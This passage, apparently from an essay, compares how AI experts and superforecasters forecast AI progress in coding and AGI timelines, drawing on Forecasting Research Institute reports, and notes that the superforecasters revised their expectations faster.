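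Programming was similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, so the score is a rough measure of ability.

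Todd judged that AI experts did better than superforecasters over these 18 months, as specialists had on AI in the earlier tournament. By spring 2026, however, the superforecasters had revised their expectations more than the experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Superforecasters also expected AGI earlier, in 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

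A fixed disposition can't explain that reversal. The generalists began with lower expectations and then changed them faster. This may be because they were less committed to a particular view, although the panel doesn't test that explanation.

The panel's published results also don't compare research traditions. They group people by where they work and their broad profession, so a university roboticist and a university language researcher would both count as computer scientists. But the organisers have already asked the panel a round of questions about robotics. If they also recorded each computer scientist's specialism, they could check whether roboticists expected slower progress in handling objects than language researchers did.
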